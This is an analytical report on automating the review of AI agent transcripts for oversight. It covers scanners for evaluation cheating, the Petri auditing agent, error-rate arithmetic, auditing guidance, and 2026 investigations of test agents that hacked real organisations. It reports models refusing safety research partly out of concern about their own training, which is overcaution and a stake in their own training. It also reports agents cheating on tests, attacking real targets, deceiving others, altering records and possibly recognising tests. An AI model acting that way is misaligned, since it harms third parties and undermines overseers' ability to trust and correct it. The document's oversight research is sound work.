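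Automated review is most useful for finding rare problems. Someone who read 100 random transcripts from each benchmark would have about a one in four chance of seeing any successful cheating in Cybench, but would almost certainly notice the crashed servers in CVE-Bench. The crashes may have distorted the results substantially. For example, if agents had appeared to solve 20% of the CVE-Bench tasks, about a quarter of those successes would have been false.

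Getting the reviewers to this point took a lot of human work. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with "overzealous" reviewers, which might flag any internet search, because false alarms are easier to remove than missed cases are to find. CAISI's staff read the flagged cases and narrowed the rules. The reviewers had trouble telling whether an agent had solved the task, so staff gave them the score. The reviewers also mistook legitimate solutions for cheating, particularly in hacking tasks, where the flag an agent must find can be hidden in many ways. They became much more reliable once CAISI gave them the intended solutions.

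CAISI's own instructions to the agents were partly at fault. On CVE-Bench, it had forbidden them to look up more information about a security flaw, though it considered it reasonable for them to download the program's source code, as a human researcher would. Clearer rules led to fewer false alarms. Because of the review, CAISI also decided to run its coding tests offline and to limit internet use in its hacking tests to installing software and visiting approved websites.

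AISI did a similar analysis of its hacking tests in July 2026. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested sometimes tried to cheat. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. These rates are higher than CAISI's partly because they include failed attempts, and the two bodies also used different models and tasks.

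AISI also tried two cheaper detection methods. It asked models whether they had done anything suspicious, but they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. It also read their written reasoning, but models often cheated without mentioning it there. A scanner therefore has to examine what the agent did as well as how it described its actions.

### Agents that design the audit

A scanner can only find behaviour that the test gave the model a chance to show. Automated auditing agents go a step further and create the situations too. The developer Anthropic released one called Petri in October 2025. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model would help to cover up fraud. Petri would work through the problem roughly as follows:

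1. The evaluator writes a short "seed" instruction, such as "see whether the model hides false invoices when its manager asks it to".
2. A language model acting as auditor invents a company, a job for the tested model and the tools it can use.
3. The auditor talks to the tested model over many turns. It plays the manager and makes up the results of each tool call, such as the contents of an inbox.
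4. If the conversation leads nowhere, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try something else.
5. An LLM judge scores the finished transcript against a fixed set of criteria.

Petri comes with more than 170 seeds, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. It automates some of the adversarial testing that made up much of the labour in Stein and colleagues' estimate. However, it can't replace all the experts in that estimate, because they were looking for dangerous knowledge and Petri mostly tests for bad behaviour.

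Anthropic reports that the AI Security Institute (AISI) used Petri before the tool's public release to build evaluations for its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models sometimes suspected they were being tested, which may make them behave better than usual. AISI therefore built software on top of Petri to imitate a coding agent at work inside an AI company. In this more realistic setting, models considered the possibility of a test much less often.

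The institute mainly tested whether four models would secretly sabotage AI safety research, and it confirmed no cases. But Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, for reasons that included concern about taking part in their own training. Refusals are less alarming than sabotage, but they would hinder a company that relied on the model for this research.

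The absence of sabotage is only moderately reassuring. Both models could distinguish the test scenarios from real use when asked directly, so they may have recognised a test without mentioning it. A finding of sabotage would also have been limited evidence, because it would have shown that a model can misbehave in an invented situation but not how often it does so in real use.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures meant to stop models from noticing that they are being tested. Anthropic later handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs so that people would see its results as neutral. AISI's Red Team now works on the tool too.

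### What people still do, and who they are

AISI still reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations, to make sure cheating hasn't inflated the scores. It doesn't specify whether its staff read every transcript or a selection. It knows of no successful cheating by models in the results it reports. The extra checking delays those results, and AISI worries that faster product releases will leave evaluators too little time for it. CAISI expects evaluators to keep combining automated review with manual inspection, for example by using software to choose which transcripts a person reads first.

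People also do most of the work that comes before a scan. They write the tasks and reference solutions, choose the seeds, define what counts as a refusal or as cheating, and label the examples used to test the scanner. Some problems are discovered outside the transcripts. When agents in one of AISI's tests acted against real organisations in July 2026, the first sign was unusual data transfers that AISI's security team noticed, according to its *Incident Report*.

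Some newer software is meant to help human reviewers. In October 2026 AISI released Transect, which helps evaluators follow an agent's work, decide what to investigate and check their interpretation against the transcript. Such a tool makes review easier without having software do a larger share of it.

The people who do this work have a different background from most supervisors. AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, and has since published work from specialised groups on engineering, cyberattacks, biology and the control of AI agents. Its staff build many of their own tools. At CAISI, the team that built the transcript reviewer could trace a false alarm to an unclear instruction and fix it themselves. At a bank supervisor, the same fix might involve an examiner, the IT department and a vendor, and perhaps a new reporting rule.

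The evaluators already had technical skill and used it to build their tools, so they are poor evidence that a body short of such skill can use automation to make up for it. Other bodies can now get many of those tools for free, but a regulator that uses them still needs someone who can tell when a scanner is wrong. Inspect, Scout and Petri are open source, and in June 2026 AISI released more of the software and methods behind its evaluations.

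## When an automated finding can be relied on

Premise 4 of the argument for automation is that an oversight body can rely on the results. Whether it can depends on how it uses them. It might use them to decide which transcripts a person reads, to count how often a model does something, or to support a formal finding that a company broke a rule.

When a tool only lists items for a person to read, a false alarm wastes a few minutes. When its results are counted, false alarms and misses both distort the total, but an evaluator who knows their rates can correct for them. In a formal finding, a single uncaught false alarm can lead to an unjust penalty, and the company's lawyers will look for such errors.

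### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 transcripts, and in 1% of them (100) the agent hid a mistake from the user. A scanner catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900. It flags 90 + 495 = 585 transcripts in total. Only 90 of those flags, about 15%, are correct, and the scanner misses 10 transcripts in which the agent hid a mistake.

This is an excellent way to choose which transcripts to read. Someone has to read 585 instead of 10,000, a reduction of 94%. A random sample of 585 would contain, on average, about six of the 100 cases.

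A flag alone is very weak evidence against a company, because 85% of the scanner's flags are wrong. The scanner flags only 5% of transcripts without the behaviour, but there are 99 of those for every transcript with it. If the behaviour occurred in only 0.1% of transcripts, about 98% of the same scanner's flags would be wrong. A scanner can therefore do well on a validation set where the behaviour is common, yet produce mostly false flags in a collection where it is rare.

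The evaluator also doesn't know that the scanner missed ten cases. To find out, someone has to read some of the 9,415 transcripts it didn't flag. If a share m of those contain the behaviour, the chance that n random readings all come out clean is

(1 − m)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−mn)

If the missed share is m, the chance that n readings are all clean falls to 5% when mn is about 3. So after n clean readings, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the missed share is below about 3/n.

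| Unflagged transcripts read, all clean | Upper bound on the missed share | Missed cases this allows | Total transcripts read | Reading saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | unknown | 585 | 94% |
| 300 | 1% | about 94 | 885 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 28 | 1,585 | 84% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 9 | 3,585 | 64% |

Finding no missed cases in 300 readings doesn't rule out 94 missed cases overall, which would mean the scanner caught only about half of all cases. Lowering the upper bound on missed cases to 0.1% takes about a third of the work the scanner saves.

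In this example the evaluator probably couldn't get that bound. Ten missed cases among 9,415 is just over 0.1%, so the evaluator would find about three in 3,000 readings. That would show that the scanner misses cases, and the upper bound would be about 0.26%, or 24 cases.

An easier check is to run the scanner on transcripts known to contain the behaviour. If it catches 90 out of 100, its true catch rate is probably between 83% and 94%. But 100 realistic cases are hard to get. Cases the evaluator writes will probably be more obvious than natural ones, and cases collected with an earlier scanner will leave out whatever that scanner missed.

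### Language models that audit websites

The FCA piloted language models as website auditors, an example of a tool that helps staff choose where to look. The models looked for "sludge", which is design that puts obstacles in a customer's way, such as making a subscription hard to cancel. Traditionally, a person does a sludge audit by clicking through each website as a customer would, but in the pilot, language models did the audits while playing different kinds of consumer.

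The DRCF reports that the models in the pilot did many audits quickly, but that staff had to work on the instructions to get consistent output, the models sometimes misinterpreted web pages, and human review was still essential. It gives no error rates and no comparison with people auditing the same websites, so outsiders can't work out how many bad sites the models would miss.

The pilot therefore supports only the conclusion that language models can suggest websites for a person to examine. An official can check each suggestion in a few minutes by retracing the customer's steps, but the FCA would also need people to audit a sample of the websites the models passed.

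Investigators can prove drip pricing from a website by comparing the first price with the price at checkout, but they can't prove some other harmful designs this way. If a shop advertises a coat as "was £80, now £40", they need the shop's records to know whether it ever charged £80. They also need records to check a claim that only two coats are left. Even a model that read every page perfectly could only flag such claims as suspicious.

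In another design, a person still browses the website. Mills, Mills and Sunstein (2025), in *ManipulationDetect*, present a browser plug-in that uses AI to highlight and record potentially manipulative techniques in real time. They say earlier auditing tools were largely manual, which forced a trade-off between time, cost and scale. The auditor can see immediately whether a highlight is right, but presumably saves less time than with a model that browses alone.

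### Counting with an imperfect judge

In the worked example, the scanner flags 5.85% of the transcripts although only 1% contain the behaviour. An evaluator that published the flag rate would overstate the problem almost sixfold. If it knows the scanner's catch rate c and false-alarm rate f, it can correct the figure:

true share = (flagged share − f) / (c − f)

With the numbers above, this gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01, which is right. But when the behaviour is rare, a small error in f changes the estimate a lot. If the evaluator believed that f was 4%, it would estimate 2.2%, and at 5.5% it would estimate 0.4%. People would have to label about 7,300 innocent transcripts to know f to within half a percentage point. It would be much easier to read the 585 flagged transcripts, count the real cases and add an estimate for the misses.

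The problem nearly disappears for common behaviour. If the agent hid a mistake in 40% of transcripts, the same mistaken values of f would change the estimate by less than a percentage point. An automated count of a frequent behaviour, such as refusals by a cautious model, can therefore be quite accurate even when individual labels are often wrong.

Comparing two models is also easier than getting an exact count, provided that the scanner makes the same mistakes on both, which isn't guaranteed. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from AISI, cites research in which LLM judges gave higher scores to their own output, and to longer answers regardless of quality. It describes a statistical method for finding such biases while evaluating the models.

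A person and an LLM judge grade the same answers, and a regression separates the effect of the grader from the effect of the model that wrote the answer. In a simple version, each score depends on an underlying quantity

φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model

Here "grader" is +1 for the LLM judge and −1 for the person, and "model" is +1 for model A and −1 for model B. The average is β₀, the judge differs from the person by 2β₁, and model A differs from model B by 2β₂. The regression also estimates the cut-off points that turn φ into a score from 1 to 10, so the step from 5 to 6 need not be as big as the step from 9 to 10. The researcher can add a term for each combination of grader and model to check for favouritism, or a term for the length of the answer.

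Dubois and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictional researcher who has graded 100 answers by hand. Her LLM judge is stricter than she is, but this doesn't affect her choice between the two models she is comparing, because the judge is equally strict with both. Later she uses two judges, one from each model's family, and each seems to favour the model from its own family. The uncertainty ranges partly overlap, so she would need more data to be sure. Favouritism is harder to establish than general strictness, and more harmful, because it can change which model scores higher.

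The method can also show why graders disagree. In another example, the graders had mostly been using different parts of the scale, which is easy to correct. A standard measure of agreement was below zero, normally a good reason to discard the judge, but agreement rose substantially once the researcher adjusted for each grader's average strictness. The adjustment wouldn't have helped if the judge had been grading at random.

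All the data in these examples are simulated, so the paper shows how to test a judge but not how reliable any real judge is. The method also treats human scores as the standard, so if the human scorer was too generous, a more accurate judge would look too strict. People must also grade the kind of material the judge will assess, which offsets some of the time the judge saves.

### Who answers for a formal finding

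Company auditors have the clearest rule about responsibility. In Britain they answer to the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which published guidance in March 2026 on audit firms' use of generative and agentic AI in their work. Firms can use these tools, but under auditing standards "the human auditor is always accountable", according to the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026). The firm and its Responsible Individuals, the named people in charge of audits, are responsible for the audit and can't defend a bad one by blaming the software.

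Others in the profession take a similar view. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes international auditing standards, held roundtables on technology. Participants expected AI agents to coordinate whole audits eventually but regarded human oversight as non-negotiable, according to the IAASB (2026). The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR), an association of national regulators, published a report on audit technology in April 2026. The report covers measures expected of audit firms, according to Mondo Visione's *International Forum Of Independent Audit Regulators Published The New Report* (2026). This fits the principle that the firm is responsible whatever tool it uses. IFIAR (2026) cautions that its observations aren't a comprehensive assessment of the tools' effectiveness.

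The accountability rule makes mistakes less likely only if the person responsible checks the work. How much checking is enough? The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) sets no pass mark. It says the confidence an auditor needs depends on how the auditor will use the output, and that thorough testing of the tool can justify lighter review. Its example of a tool that summarises board minutes shows how cautious this can be in practice:

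1. The software divides the minutes into sections and gives each one an identifier.
2. A language model summarises each meeting separately.
3. The model looks through all the minutes for themes that appear only across meetings.
4. It combines the results into one summary and cites the section behind each statement.
5. The auditor reads the summary, and then reads the minutes.

The last step takes up much of the time that a summary would normally save. The hypothetical firm requires this step because it doubts that current models are consistent enough without it. The summary can still help the auditor by showing her where to read closely, and it may point out something she would have missed.

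Elsewhere the FRC is more permissive, and lets a firm accept a higher risk of faulty output if the procedure as a whole leaves a lower risk of a wrong audit than the alternatives. For example, software may examine every transaction where an auditor would have examined a sample, but give weaker evidence about each one. This is a good argument for scanners too, since weak evidence about 10,000 transcripts can be more useful than strong evidence about 50. The FRC requires that the firm not overstate how persuasive the evidence is.

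An auditor can also misuse a correct result. In another of the FRC's examples, a tool checks contracts for leases and summarises the parts that contain them. An auditor who mistakes this for a summary of the whole contract may never look for other obligations that belong in the accounts. Treating "no refusals found" in a transcript as "nothing wrong with this run" would be the same mistake.

The accountability rule works well for a finding that a company did something wrong. A person reads the flagged transcript, confirms what happened and cites the relevant messages. The transcript is then the evidence, so the scanner's false-alarm rate no longer matters much. The company can dispute what the messages mean, but it gains little by attacking the software that found them.

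An automated finding is harder to rely on when it is favourable. If an auditor reports that a developer's model never sabotaged its users' work, there is no transcript to cite. The claim depends on how many cases the scanner missed, which is expensive to measure in the worked example. Private auditors who verify developers' safety claims will often have to make such statements. An audit firm that makes one carelessly risks a penalty from its regulator, whereas METR or CAISI would mostly risk its reputation.

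### Whether people really check

A serious objection is that people may start to approve automated findings without checking them, as Reed and colleagues warn. If staff no longer do the work themselves, an organisation may also end up with nobody who can spot an error. The FRC tells auditors to guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. It also mentions that audit firms risk losing human expertise, but its guidance does not cover this risk.

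The best direct evidence comes from *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), in which 71 university students, most with no experience of attacking AI systems, tried to make an AI shopping assistant misbehave. Each student worked for 12 minutes without help and 12 minutes with three AI agents, and about half had the help first. One agent suggested attacks, one flagged possible failures in the conversation and one drafted the report.

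The average share of attacks that a student judged successful rose from 4.0% to 14.2% with help. Students rated 43% of assisted attacks as high or critical in severity, compared with 14% of unassisted ones. In sessions where the drafting agent was available, students submitted 160 reports, 150 of them unedited. The detecting agent flagged a failure in 275 attacks, and the student's label for the type of failure matched the agent's in 96% of them.

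The unedited reports are strong evidence that people under time pressure will submit a machine's draft unchanged. Some of the drafts may have needed no changes, but probably not 94% of them. The 96% is harder to interpret. The detecting agent flagged 275 of 310 attacks, but the students counted only 51 of the 310 as successful. So they must have judged at least 224 of the flagged attacks unsuccessful, even though they nearly always kept the agent's label. Perhaps they kept the label because it no longer mattered, or counted only the kind of failure they had been aiming for. In any case, they didn't accept all of the agent's findings.

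The rise in successful attacks is also less certain than it looks, because no independent expert judged the conversations. The students may have found more failures, or the detecting agent may have persuaded them to count more things as failures. The second explanation is plausible because even attacks that students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time in the assisted condition, compared with 4.4% without help. Park and colleagues suggest that students learned from the attacks they had seen. That may be true, but the detecting agent was also influencing how they judged the results.

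The students had 12 minutes and nothing at stake. A professional who can lose her licence over an audit she signs has much more reason to read it. But she may have hundreds of findings to review, and a tool that has been right for months gives her less reason to expect a mistake. The study was too short to show whether people lose skill, which would take months or years.

The main reply to the objection is that people also miss a lot without machines. Nobody reads 10,000 transcripts with full attention, so without a scanner, reviewers would realistically read only a small sample. If the reviewers in the worked example were careless and recognised only half of the real cases among the scanner's flags, they would still find 45. Perfectly careful reviewers reading 585 random transcripts would find about six on average. In the student study, some participants said the detecting agent had caught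 problems they would have overlooked.

This reply is convincing when automation is used to choose what to read, but not when it is used to make formal findings. In the example, a reviewer who approves every flag makes 495 false accusations and 90 true ones. People checking a sample would find far fewer real cases, but they wouldn't make false accusations on that scale. Premise 4 is therefore easiest to accept where careless checking does the least harm.

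Oversight bodies can test whether their reviewers are paying attention by, for example, mixing 20 transcripts they know to be innocent into the flagged pile. A reviewer who confirms the flag on 15 of them isn't reading carefully, and the test adds only 20 readings. As another safeguard, the FRC suggests that the reviewer form her own view of some or all of the material and compare it with the tool's. This also keeps her in practice, but it takes nearly as long as doing the work by hand, so most bodies could do it only for a sample.

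The tools need testing as well. Park and colleagues interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI systems in online commerce, and the practitioners wanted the auditing agents to be evaluated too. They asked when the attack-suggesting agent had last been updated and whether it covered current ways of breaking a model's safeguards. One worried that AI-generated attacks would all start to resemble each other. Four people from one industry can't represent auditors in general, but the FRC similarly suggests that firms consider retesting a tool when its components change, when they want to use it for something new, when it performs badly or when enough time has passed.

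The practitioners also wanted to repeat a successful attack after the developer fixed the problem, to see whether it still worked. This requires keeping the auditing tools the same, but auditors also need to update them to keep up with new attacks. If the failure rate falls from 10% to 5% after the detecting agent is updated, the model may be safer or the new detector may be missing more failures. The oversight body can find out which by keeping the old transcripts and running both versions of the detector on them.

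## Two investigations of 2026 that used automated reading

In July 2026, AI agents acted against real organisations during two cybersecurity tests, and investigators had to work out quickly what the agents had done. Both investigations used language models or other scanners to read transcripts. These cases give a better idea of how automated reading performs under pressure than a planned evaluation would.

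In one case, agents that the developer OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used OpenAI's records to examine the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, worked under contract to METR. In the other case, AISI investigated one of its own tests.

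### Too much to read in six days

The records from OpenAI included about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. Even if they averaged one million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read them, or about 38 years of full-time work. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices. They say they had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents", and that a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in that time.

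Most of the reading went to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The investigators ran twelve "sweeps", each of which searched all the transcripts for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. A sweep and its follow-up went roughly like this:

1. The model read every transcript in stretches and listed the most relevant entries in each.
2. It explained each entry and rated its importance from 1 to 5.
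3. An AI analysis agent read the top-rated entries and a random selection of the others. Sometimes it had a sub-agent read a whole transcript and answer questions about it.
4. The analysis agent wrote up how common the behaviour was and described the most noteworthy episodes.
5. The investigators read the write-up and checked some of the passages behind it.

Reading the agents' analysis became the bottleneck. Automation had reduced an otherwise impossible amount of reading, but the analysis still ran to well over a thousand pages, which would take one person more than 33 hours at two minutes a page. Wijk and colleagues, three people with other work to do, didn't have time to use much of the final analysis from three of the twelve sweeps, and they read the analysis from a fourth quickly.

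The investigators read many of the agents' messages themselves, and passages from many transcripts. The analysis agents had selected most of those passages, but the investigators also read some random ones and some that OpenAI's staff pointed out. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. For some of the episodes in their report, they couldn't read enough of the transcript to confirm the AI's account.

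### How they checked the AI's work

The checks varied a great deal in quality, and the best ones compared the AI's work with a known answer.

| Work done with AI | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating when each action happened | Predicted about 139,000 known times as if they were unknown, and got exact times for 20 actions from OpenAI | Half the predictions were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours off |
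| Finding which agent wrote each of 100 random messages | OpenAI repeated an earlier version with a larger sample | Found the agent for 99 |
| Sorting messages by type with text patterns | Read samples from each category, but didn't inspect every pattern closely | Some categories were far from complete |
| Sorting messages by project with a language model | No time to inspect what context the model received | The model often confused two categories, so the investigators merged them |
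| Searching for behaviours in twelve sweeps | Spot checks and follow-up by other AI agents | Many useful examples, but also misses and misleading summaries |

The time estimates are probably good enough for a general chronology. But the known times tended to cluster, so the test measured accuracy mostly where there was plenty of information. Estimates near the start or end of a transcript could be off by hours.

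The search for the messages' authors was the most valuable check because it tested whether OpenAI had supplied all the relevant transcripts. On their second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They drew 100 random messages and had an analysis agent look for the author of each. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the agent found authors for only three of those, so most of the relevant activity seemed to be missing from the transcripts.

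OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found authors for six of the fifteen, so the analysis agent had missed half of the matches it could have made. The agent's conclusion was still right. OpenAI's larger test found that those transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity, and the company then assembled a much more complete set of transcripts.

With the larger set, the agent identified the likely author of 99 out of 100 messages. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their transcripts accounted for "well over 95%" of activity on the main message board. This claim is slightly too strong for a sample of 100, since a true share of 95% would produce at least 99 matches about 4% of the time. Some transcripts had gaps, so the investigators estimate that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the activity.

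### Mistakes and less certain conclusions

Some of the analysis agents' mistakes were simple. One left a lot of data out of an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. A third, assigned to look for anything interesting, made many claims that didn't hold up, though it also found some good examples of conflict between agents.

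GPT-5.6 Sol also made mistakes of interpretation, often uncritically adopting the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. In one episode, an agent gave an innocent description of a harmful change to someone else's code, and the analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had another analysis agent review the episode, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, partly because other agents had approved it. Asking the same model for a second opinion is a weak check when both copies have the same bias.

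The agents had also altered some of the records under review, and the sweep for these alterations missed several that the investigators found by other means.

These problems matter less when a behaviour is common, because common behaviours are fairly easy to count. One sweep indicated that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents on the message board took part in the attack. If the sweep had the same error rates as the scanner in the earlier worked example, the true number would be about 750. But Wijk and colleagues don't describe testing their sweeps on transcripts labelled by people, so the actual error rates are unknown.

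The finding that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans is much less certain. The investigators say their scans can't rule out considerably stronger examples, especially if there were only a few. They also worry that the model's summaries may have described the agents' reasoning too charitably or made their coordination look more impressive than it was. Such errors matter less for a count than for a judgement about motives, which can depend on a few episodes that a model chose and described.

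Wijk and colleagues didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. This is a reasonable worry because the model was also a subject of the investigation, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. An investigator could reduce the risk by giving some of the same transcripts to another company's model, if the developer allowed confidential records to leave its systems.

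The investigators are less confident in their understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can examine manually. They think a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the AI's mistakes. A summary with the same title, published a day later (Greenblatt, 2026), gives the main numbers and lists what was out of scope, but leaves out the warning about unreliable analysis agents.

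### What OpenAI provided and what it could remove

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but the investigators used about $400,000 of free credits for the company's models. That is roughly $300 per transcript, and the total for this one incident equals about 4% of CAISI's annual budget. The cost may not be typical, since the transcripts were unusually long and the investigators repeated some of the analysis as more data arrived.

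They also needed privileges that an ordinary customer might not get. OpenAI raised their processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. Reading 1.3 billion tokens twelve times would take at least six and a half hours at the original limit, but about 40 minutes at the higher one. On a two-day visit, that difference could determine whether they had time to correct a badly worded question and run it again.

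OpenAI's safety filters also interfered with the investigation, because the model was reading about hacking. The company gave the investigators access to the model without the filters, and they call this access crucial for their work. A regulator that bought a normal subscription to the same model might find that the filters keep it from reading the evidence.

The agreement covered seven questions about the agents' behaviour, including one that OpenAI had asked to add. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's own investigation. The investigators couldn't retrieve data directly from OpenAI's systems, but they could ask for more data, and OpenAI provided it several times.

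The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Their private report contained more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state that, except where they note otherwise in the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

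Some of the redactions make the work harder to check. For example, the investigators calculated that 7.5% of the agents' activity on the message board was missing because of technical resets. They considered this too high and settled on 3–4%, but OpenAI redacted their reasons, so outsiders can't verify the adjustment. The lower figure agrees with the author search, so it may well be right.

OpenAI also gave feedback on structure, emphasis and tone. The investigators acknowledge that they knew a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this influence, though readers can't tell how a less diplomatic version would have differed.

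The process took four weeks, from the agreement on 29 July to publication on 26 August. Six of those days were on site. Much of the remaining time went on drafting, feedback, redactions and waiting for better data, and faster reading does little to shorten these steps.

### AISI's review of its own test

AISI had fewer obstacles because the transcripts came from its own tests. It had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team running the test started reading the agent's activity within minutes and soon found that the agent had acted against a real software project. Within about an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines.

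Staff reviewed all 122 runs over what AISI calls "the following hours and days", using automated transcript scanning and expert manual analysis. They found 19 actions outside the limits of the test, across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The findings were public by 4 August, a week after the alert, when Axios reported them in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

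AISI's post doesn't separate what the scanners found from what the experts found. Most likely, the scanners flagged suspicious passages, and the experts decided which actions were out of bounds and how serious they were. Those decisions were difficult because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and hadn't told them to avoid deceiving people.

Automated reading played no reported part in raising the alarm. The behaviour had begun three days earlier, on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Reading even a few transcripts by hand might have helped, because someone who read ten of the 122 runs at random would have had about a 59% chance of picking at least one of the ten with out-of-bounds behaviour.

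AISI is introducing monitoring that can flag or block such actions as they happen. This is harder than reviewing old transcripts. A monitor that blocks actions may ruin a legitimate test with a false alarm, and if it misses an attack, the attack may continue while everyone assumes the monitor is working.

The institute also had to find out whether similar behaviour had gone unnoticed in earlier tests. It scanned about 40,000 older transcripts containing nearly four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. At five seconds a message, one person would need more than three working years to read them. With a few more weeks, experts could plausibly have reviewed the 122 runs without a scanner, but not the older transcripts.

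Anthropic had a similar problem after four incidents in which its models reached the internet during tests that were supposed to be offline. It first searched transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had its model Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the search. Anthropic reports that the scan found all four known incidents and no others as serious. This result is encouraging but is weak evidence about how many incidents the scan misses, because a scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen.

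AISI took much longer to explain why Mythos 5 had behaved this way than to count what it did, and published its follow-up on 23 October, almost three months after the alert. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) describes the main method. Researchers gave the model a summary of its actions up to a certain point, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. They also changed the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model attacked just as often.

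Anthropic published a separate analysis the same day. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Investigators can use replays to test an explanation, whereas a transcript only contains what the agent did and wrote once. Such tests matter here because Mythos 5 often agreed that the attack would be harmful and then went ahead, so its statements were a poor guide to its actions. The investigators at OpenAI couldn't run replays with the main model in their case because OpenAI had deactivated it and closed it to researchers.

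AISI's review also had no outside check. AISI had investigated its own mistakes, including the decision to leave internet access open, and said it intended to have METR conduct an independent review.

### Why these teams could automate so quickly

Most securities regulators told IOSCO that they adopted new tools for efficiency. Without automation, the investigators at OpenAI, and AISI when it reviewed its old transcripts, would have had to leave most of the evidence unread. That is a good reason to accept a tool with known faults, and it applies to any oversight body that must respond to a large incident within weeks.

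But few such bodies could have done the same work. In two days on their second visit, Wijk and colleagues decoded files, reconstructed the timing of events, began tracing messages to their authors and ran their first systematic sweeps. AISI already had its own scanning software and people who knew how to use it. A regulator that first had to hire a vendor might have spent all four weeks arranging the contract.

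Skill also affected how much the investigators trusted the results. METR had found that AI agents show poor judgement in this sort of analysis, so its staff knew to look for mistakes. A less experienced team with the same credits could also have produced a thousand pages of analysis, but it might not have thought to check whether the first 285 transcripts were complete. It would then have based its conclusions on less than a third of the activity.

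## Access, cost and dependence on the developers under review

The investigators at OpenAI had the skill to notice that transcripts were missing, but only OpenAI could supply them. No tool can read evidence that a developer withholds, and evaluators also depend on developers for the best models for reading the evidence they do get. Both problems count against premise 5, that an oversight body stays independent when it relies on automated results.

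### How much access an audit needs

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much to trust an audit's conclusion. Each level includes the access of the previous level and adds more.

| Level | Access the auditor gets | Duration | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | Undisclosed systems, and gaps between documents and practice |
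| 2. Moderate | Samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use, safety documents, interviews with staff | Months | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | The internals of all models, training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Years | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4. Very high | Tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections, several independent audit teams | Continuous | Entirely new methods of evasion |

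In January 2026 they thought auditors could already do level 1 and might manage level 2 by the middle of the year. They expected levels 3 and 4 in 2027 at the earliest, and only with heavy investment.

Automation matters more at the higher levels. A level 1 auditor can automate the tests and read the results with a scanner. At level 3, software would continuously track how models behave, where the company deploys them and how it uses its computers, and look for training runs the company hasn't disclosed. People couldn't do this by hand, but the software works only if the developer connects it to its systems. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate wherever feasible, using methods that others can audit. They would keep some loosely structured attempts to break a model, because these turn up failures nobody anticipated.

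Even an auditor with a lot of access can't easily prove that it has seen everything. Somebody can switch off a safety feature in seconds and leave little trace. The auditor can partly address this by comparing the company's total computing use with the work it has disclosed. If the company's chips ran for 100 million hours and the disclosed work explains 80 million, the auditor can ask about the other 20 million. Software can easily make this comparison, but the company supplies both numbers, so for the highest levels of assurance the auditor would need logs that the company can't alter.

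Finding out why a model misbehaved takes different access from finding out what it did. After the Hugging Face attack, METR listed what independent investigators would need, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*:

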